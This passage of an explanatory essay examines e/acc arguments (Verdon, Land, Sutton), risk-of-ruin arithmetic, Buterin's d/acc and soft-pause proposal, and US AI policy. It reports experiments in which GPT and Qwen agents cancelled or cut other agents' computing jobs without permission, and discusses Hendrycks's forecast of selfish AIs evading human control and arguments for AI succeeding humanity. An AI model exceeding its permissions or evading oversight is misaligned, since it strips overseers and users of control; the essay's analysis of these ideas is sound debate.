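If each invention has a probability p of 10% of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving ten inventions is 35%, and the chance of surviving 44 is less than 1%. If every invention that does not end civilisation triples its energy use, average energy use across all possible outcomes grows 2.7-fold with each invention (0.9 × 3), reaching more than 20,000 times its original level after ten. Someone who wanted to maximise expected growth would therefore carry on even as extinction became almost certain, while someone who wanted civilisation to persist, as Verdon now says he does, would wait until p had fallen.

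The result depends on p staying the same. If the risk started at 10% and halved with every invention, the chance of surviving an endless series of inventions would be about 81%. Accelerationists expect progress to bring this kind of protection. Verdon, for example, told Hsu that a fast-growing civilisation will be able to defend itself against asteroids. Asteroids arrive at a certain rate per million years, so a civilisation that develops quickly spends less time exposed to them. But the dangers Leahy has in mind arrive with the inventions themselves, so inventing faster brings them sooner.

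When asked what he would do, Leahy said he thought institutions were not yet able to handle very powerful technology. In interviews from the same day, released as MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024), he discussed the need for institutions that are dynamic, competent and incorruptible. Verdon agreed that institutions should improve but thought it was far too early to act on AI. When Leahy asked how anyone would recognise the right time, Verdon said little more than that it had not come. Leahy should also explain how good institutions would have to be before he trusted them.

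The two men disagree less about physics than the debate suggests. Leahy describes life as a process that "rides entropy", but he also distinguishes three parts of morality: knowledge, decisions, and a part he calls aesthetic, which is roughly what a person finds worth having. Thermodynamics can inform the first two.

### What Verdon could reply

Verdon could offer people advice instead of claiming that what they should do follows from how the universe works. He came close to this when he told Hsu that anyone who wants to be part of the future should "lean in", for the sake of their family, company, clan or "whatever you're trying to have persisted". Such advice is consistent with Hume's argument, because the listener supplies the goal and the facts only show how to reach it. Anyone with a different goal is also free to ignore the advice.

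The advice also depends on whether Verdon's prediction is true. He predicts that technologists will pass on more of their genes and ideas, while people who retreat from technology will select themselves out. Hsu joked that such people could always join the Amish. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to 401,000 in 2024. The Amish have large families, and most of their children stay in the community. They depend on the technological society around them for markets, hospitals and defence, so not everyone could live as they do, but they are succeeding so far in passing on their genes and customs.

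Like Verdon, Marxists in the 1890s had to explain why they were campaigning for something they called inevitable. The German philosopher Rudolf Stammler remarked that nobody founds a party to bring about a lunar eclipse. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov answered that human action is among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse. Verdon's appeal to hyperstition amounts to the same answer, and it is a fair one. But if human effort is one of the causes, people can withhold it or work against the outcome, so they need a reason to choose. Inevitability cannot be that reason, since doctors treat patients even though every patient eventually dies.

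His question about friendship suggests a more promising argument. If selection gave us all our values because they helped our ancestors persist, persistence may seem to be the real value underneath. But selection also gave people sexual desire because it leads to children, and couples who use contraception are not making a mistake about what sex is for. The philosopher Sharon Street went further in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), arguing that the evolutionary origin of our values makes it hard to believe that they track moral truths independent of us. If she is right, the value of persistence is at least as open to doubt as the value of friendship, because the fear of death is one of the clearest products of selection.

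### What is supposed to persist?

Even people who accept persistence as the goal have to decide what should persist. Verdon told Hsu that we have evolved to maximise the "mutual information of our selfish bits with the future", where the bits are genes and memes, or ideas that spread by copying. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose that each generation copies a long string of random ones and zeros, and that each symbol has a 1% chance of flipping every time. After n generations, the chance that a symbol differs from the original is

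e = (1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 2,

and each symbol still carries

I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information about the original. It starts at 1. After ten generations it is 0.56, and after a hundred it is 0.013. In one sense the string has persisted perfectly well, because it is as long as ever and still being copied. In another sense almost nothing of it is left.

Verdon recognises the trade-off. He says that a species that stays the same will fall behind its changing surroundings and die out, while one that changes quickly loses mutual information with its earlier form. He does not say how much loss to accept, and physics does not determine an acceptable amount.

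Preserving one thing can also mean losing another. A sperm donor may pass his genes to dozens of children he never meets, while a childless teacher influences hundreds of pupils. Verdon says he would upload his mind to a computer, which, if it worked, would preserve his memories but none of his genes. A civilisation could last for millennia by sacrificing each generation for the next. And if all that mattered were how long a thing lasts, a proton would be better than any living thing, because protons last far longer.

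Verdon's solution is to step back from every tribe and side with "lifelike matter" as a whole, which he calls extremely rare and precious. Physicists and astronomers can investigate how rare it is, but whether it is precious is a value judgement. This judgement is so general that it gives no species, including humans, a claim to survive.

### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it is acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humans. In 2022 Verdon and bayeslord came close to it. They wrote in the *Notes* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that Verdon is a post-humanist who thinks consciousness and intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. They predicted that future generations will look back on attachment to the human form as we look back on geocentrism. Verdon still likes the comparison, and he told Hsu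 that complaints about e/acc's lack of concern for humans are like yelling at Galileo. But Galileo's opponents held a false belief about the Earth's position, and a mother can care most about her own children without holding any such false belief.

By 2026 Verdon's tone was gentler. He told Hsu that he wanted a symbiosis in which neither humans nor machines are parasites on the other, and in which people also learn to care about the persistence of machines. He is enthusiastic about using AI to redesign human genes, for instance so that people could live on Mars. He expects some people to change their biology, some to merge with machines, and some machines to have no tie to humans. "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening," he said. He would accept machines replacing humans, though he does not call for it. When Hsu asked about people for whom nothing could compensate for the loss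 of humanity, Verdon said he understood the feeling, as a bias that evolution selects for, but he did not grant them a veto.

The *Notes* tell readers not to worry about "zombie" successors, meaning intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. Verdon and bayeslord give no evidence for this. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. If consciousness uses energy and adds nothing to performance, selection will remove it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the result as "a Disneyland without children", an economy of technological wonders with nobody to benefit from them. The reassurance also suggests that the movement cares about more than energy and persistence, since otherwise it would have no reason to mind zombies.

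Land would dismiss a different fear, that a superintelligent machine might spend its powers on something worthless, such as paperclips. The fear assumes what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", Land argued that goals cannot be separated from intelligence. Whatever an AI wants, it will find it useful to survive, gather resources and improve itself. Land thinks that all goals in nature began as means of this kind. He also thinks that a machine devoted to becoming more intelligent will defeat any rival that diverts effort to paperclips, so the winners will want intelligence for its own sake.

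But a machine that wants paperclips can follow this reasoning too. It can improve itself first, defeat its rivals, and make its paperclips afterwards. Land's conclusion holds only if the competition never ends. In that case the winners will have no effort to spare for paperclips or people, so anyone who hopes for symbiosis can't easily rely on his argument.

Land made a subtler case in "Will-to-Think" (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had pointed out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Land imagined a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land argued that refusing this pill means trusting something above intelligence. He is right, but refusing it is not obviously foolish. A father might refuse because the pill could make him stop loving his children, and it is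 hard to see what fact he would have overlooked.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defends succession in milder terms. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession is inevitable because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. This is a contestable forecast, since the most intelligent people today are not the ones in charge. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

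The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks starts from a similar forecast in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems that evade human control. Like Huxley, he concludes that people should intervene against the selection pressures.

Successionists sometimes reply that preferring humans is speciesism, a prejudice like racism. That charge applies to anyone who would deny moral standing to a conscious machine merely because it is made of silicon, but not to people who would welcome such machines and still object to being replaced by them. Sutton's comparison of AI to offspring helps to show why. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, but they have raised those children and passed on some of what they care about, and the children do not normally force them out of their home.

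## Does a policy of unrestricted AI development follow?

If civilisation should grow, or last as long as possible, the next question is whether governments should leave AI alone. Verdon concludes that they should, but most of his reasons concern markets and power and have little to do with thermodynamics. People who reject his physics can still accept those reasons.

### Verdon's case against control

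Nobody knows in advance which chips, drugs or companies will succeed, and a market lets thousands of people try different ones. Verdon described this to Hsu as having "many walkers in the landscape of ideas". A planner, however clever, can make only so many guesses. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that regulators use simple models of a chaotic system, so they cannot steer it accurately. Even total surveillance would not help, because people would still have to reduce what they saw to models that humans can understand. Verdon also thinks that badly run companies go out of business while badly run governments survive, so governments learn more slowly.

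He also worries about corruption, because whoever captures the top of a hierarchy controls everything below it. The *Notes* call this the corruption of "root nodes". Verdon told Hsu that he considers Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, a good person. But a company with the most powerful AI will attract people who want to take it over, and they may not be good. If many groups have powerful AI, an attacker gains much less by capturing one of them.

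Verdon therefore favours open-source AI, which anyone can download, run and modify. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because the stronger side could predict and manipulate the weaker. He wants a "Second Amendment" for AI computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms. He also discussed this idea in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*.

His position has softened a little. Later in the same recording, he told John Greer, who was working with Hsu on a documentary, that he used to want no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is important. He argued that a central authority receives little information and so should issue few instructions, as a central bank does when it sets a single interest rate. He said that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but that no current proposal has the right scope and that no regulation is best until people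 understand how the technology works.

These arguments are good against a detailed plan for the whole AI industry but weaker against narrow rules. Trial and error works well when the people who make the errors bear the consequences, and an AI company whose product kills strangers may not. Hsu argued that controlling AI would require a world government, since any country left out would overtake the rest. That may be true of a permanent ban, but a country can make companies report accidents or pay for damage without governing other countries.

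### Fisher's theorem and the risk of ruin

Hsu objected that people who fear AI would accept as much variance as they could get, provided the risk of a disaster for humans was as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes as disasters. As evidence of the benefits of variance, he pointed to San Francisco's start-up investors, who earn huge returns from a few unlikely successes. But an investor can lose only the money put into a start-up, and variance is much less attractive when the possible loss includes everything.

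Fisher's theorem, on which Verdon rests his case for variance, is narrower than his loose statement of it. The rate at which natural selection raises a population's mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness:

(dw̄/dt) due to selection = V_A.

Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes, which offspring reliably inherit. It excludes differences due to luck. The theorem covers only the change in mean fitness "due to selection", so mean fitness can fall even when the theorem holds exactly, if harmful mutations or worsening surroundings lower it more than selection raises it.

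The theorem describes a population in which the losers shrink and the winners take their place. Suppose that a thousand AI companies each have an independent 1% chance of collapsing every year. About ten fail each year, and the others take over their customers and learn from their mistakes. Now suppose instead that every year has a 1% chance of a single accident that destroys all the companies, along with everyone else. Each company faces the same risk as before, but no winners remain after the accident to take the losers' place. If every new approach brings its own small chance of such an accident, more variety makes the accident more likely.

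To see the effect on policy, suppose a civilisation can grow at 4% a year with a 1% annual chance of ruin, or at 2% a year with no risk. On the fast path, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it survives, it will be 50.5 times its present size, so its expected size, counting ruin as zero, is about 18.5 times the present one. On the slow path, it will be 7.2 times its present size.

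Verdon's two standards therefore lead to different choices, as they did for Leahy's dangerous inventions. Anyone maximising expected growth should stay on the fast path until the yearly risk reaches 1.9%, a level at which the chance of surviving the century is 14%. Anyone who values persistence should take the slow path. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real risk from AI.

### The risk of standing still

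Verdon replies that the slow path is also dangerous because a society that stays the same will eventually die out. In the example, someone who values persistence would switch to the fast path once the slow path's own risk of ruin exceeded 1% a year.

Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes pose far less risk than that. In "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000-year history of our species to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, which is 140 times too small. E/acc therefore has to rely on man-made dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and the AI-run dictatorship that Verdon fears. It also has to show that faster AI would reduce these dangers, since it could make some of them worse.

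The reply is much stronger if the danger from AI is temporary. Suppose that the fast path carries a 1% yearly risk for twenty years and none afterwards, because by then AI has made civilisation secure. The chance of surviving is then 82%. A slow civilisation with a constant yearly risk would have a lower chance of surviving a century if that risk were above 0.2%, and a lower chance of surviving a thousand years if it were above 0.02%. So over a long enough period, a small permanent risk outweighs a larger temporary one. This is a good reason to build advanced AI eventually, but it is compatible with waiting a few years if the wait would make those twenty years safer.

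### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees with Verdon that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. He also shares Verdon's distrust of central power. But he thinks AI needs special care, and that it matters which technologies come first as well as how fast they come. He set out this alternative, which he called d/acc, in "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), where he also criticised plans that rely on giving "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Unchained quotes him explaining that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

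A technology favours defence if it makes attacks harder or less damaging without helping attackers much. Buterin's essay covers physical defence, including infrastructure that keeps working in a war, and defence against disease, cyberattacks and misinformation. Clean indoor air is a good example. If each infected person passes a virus on to three others, cutting transmission by just over two thirds stops the outbreak, whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Air filters are also of very little use to an attacker.

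Other technologies are harder to classify. An AI that finds security holes in software helps both attackers and defenders. Verdon told Greer that the way to counter harmful uses of AI is to protect the systems under attack with better AI. This is fairly plausible for software, which defenders can sometimes repair within hours, but less so for diseases, because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture.

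The difference matters for open source, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Suppose that ten million people have a model that could help them make a dangerous virus, and that each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10% a year. Open source reduces the risk that one group will dominate everyone else, but it increases the risk that someone will misuse a model in this way. Its overall effect depends on what the model can do and how good the defences are.

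D/acc has its own weakness, because defences may come too late. Buterin is encouraged by how people dealt with smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. Those problems built up over years, which left time to correct them, but a disaster that killed everyone could not be corrected afterwards.

### Liability and the pause button

Buterin returned to the subject in January 2025 with "d/acc: one year later". *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), an English version of the essay, explains that the list of d's had grown to include "democratic". He made two proposals for regulating AI. His first choice is legal liability for the harm AI causes, which according to Coinlive would fall on AI's users, providers and developers.

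Liability fits well with Verdon's argument for markets, because it makes companies count the harm they do to others and leaves them free to choose how to avoid it. But a company can lose only what it has. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $50 trillion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit makes it consider at most 2% of that damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware. As Bitcoinist describes the scheme, the specialised chips in the most powerful computers would need signatures every week from several international bodies. If the signatures stopped, the world would lose 90–99% of its computing power for a year or two, which would give people time to respond to an emergency. The signatures would work for every such chip or for none, so the signatories could not switch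 off one company's chips and leave its rival's running.

One critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, and Buterin agreed that it was a daunting task, Coinlive reported. Verdon could add that the signatories are the kind of root node he worries about. If each body's signature is essential, a single corrupt one could threaten to shut down the world's AI unless it got what it wanted. But it could not use this power to build its own AI or decide what other people's AI does. The scheme also involves very little top-down control, because the signatories make one yes-or-no decision a week. By Verdon's central-bank standard, it should be among the least objectionable forms of regulation.

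### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

The two men met in March 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's venture capital firm. According to Coinlive, Buterin said artificial general intelligence would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he doubted that humanity could choose.

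A simple calculation supports him. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.2% yearly risk of ruin from dangers that advanced AI would remove. Waiting four years then lowers the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points, so the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. Waiting four hundred years lowers the chance of survival by 55 percentage points, which hardly any gain in safety could offset.

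Buterin named two risks from AI. It could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands, and it could make a dictatorship permanent. Coinlive reports that the second risk is the one that keeps him awake. People under past tyrannies could find ways to escape or organise, and he fears that AI surveillance could block them all. Verdon's worst fear is almost the same, so the two men disagree mainly about how to prevent such a dictatorship.

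Verdon's answer is competition. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a secondhand account from a crypto news site, summarises him as arguing that broad technological progress spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it. On this view, slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous people pull ahead. The article also points out a difficulty for both sides, that only a few companies can make or afford the hardware for the most advanced AI. Publishing a model therefore does not give everyone the means to train the next one.

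Buterin has not moved towards Verdon's view. In a 2026 post quoted by Erdscribe, he wrote that his approach to AI was about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

### Do competing AIs keep one another in check?

Verdon's policy depends on rivals staying roughly level, but faster progress could widen the gaps between them. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin noted that a leader's advantage grows if growth is faster than exponential. If the abilities of two AI systems double every year and one is six months behind, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If ability is instead proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a date at which growth would become infinite, the same six-month lead makes the leader 5% more capable when T is ten years away, 50% more capable when it is one year away,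 and seven times as capable when it is one month away. No real system would reach infinite growth, but the advantage would widen as it approached T. Copying could narrow the gap, which is an argument for open source.

Even rivals of equal strength may hinder one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of AI agents, each serving a different person, with a single agent that served everyone. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, where agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

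The teams did worse in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. As teams of another model, GPT-5.6-sol, grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent carried out a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

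The GPT and Qwen agents did restrain their peers in a way, often cancelling or cutting back their computing jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall.

These experiments do not establish that central control is better. The single agent was loyal to everyone, so they did not test what happens when the centre is corrupt, which is Verdon's main worry. The agents also had to share resources, and none had to stop a dangerous rival. Modest changes also helped the teams a great deal. Adding an agent to direct the others, with instructions to rank jobs by value, put the Claude teams ahead of the single agent in groups of four and eight. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues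 caution that systems that arise on their own may not have a team leader.

Some experimental evidence also supports variance. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average completed from 6.00 to 7.25 with a model called Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving the whole group the same number helped Gemini much less and made Sol do worse. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice every time, whatever numbers its agents received.

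The different numbers helped because they stopped agents in the same group from all doing the same thing. That supports Verdon's preference for variety, but it also means having many AIs is not enough, because a million copies of one model, or a dozen models trained similarly, may all miss the same danger.

### US policy in late 2026

Federal policy is close to what Verdon wants. He told Hsu in mid-2026 that he was "aligned with the current admin" and thought its AI policy had been good so far. Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that most proposals for governing AI were premature, though he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence would come soon. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...",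 November 2026). He also said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

Some US states have chosen to regulate AI more than Verdon would like. California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

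Verdon also wants the federal government to keep its distance from AI companies, and it has not done so. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). So a government can oppose regulation in general and still put heavy pressure on a single company.
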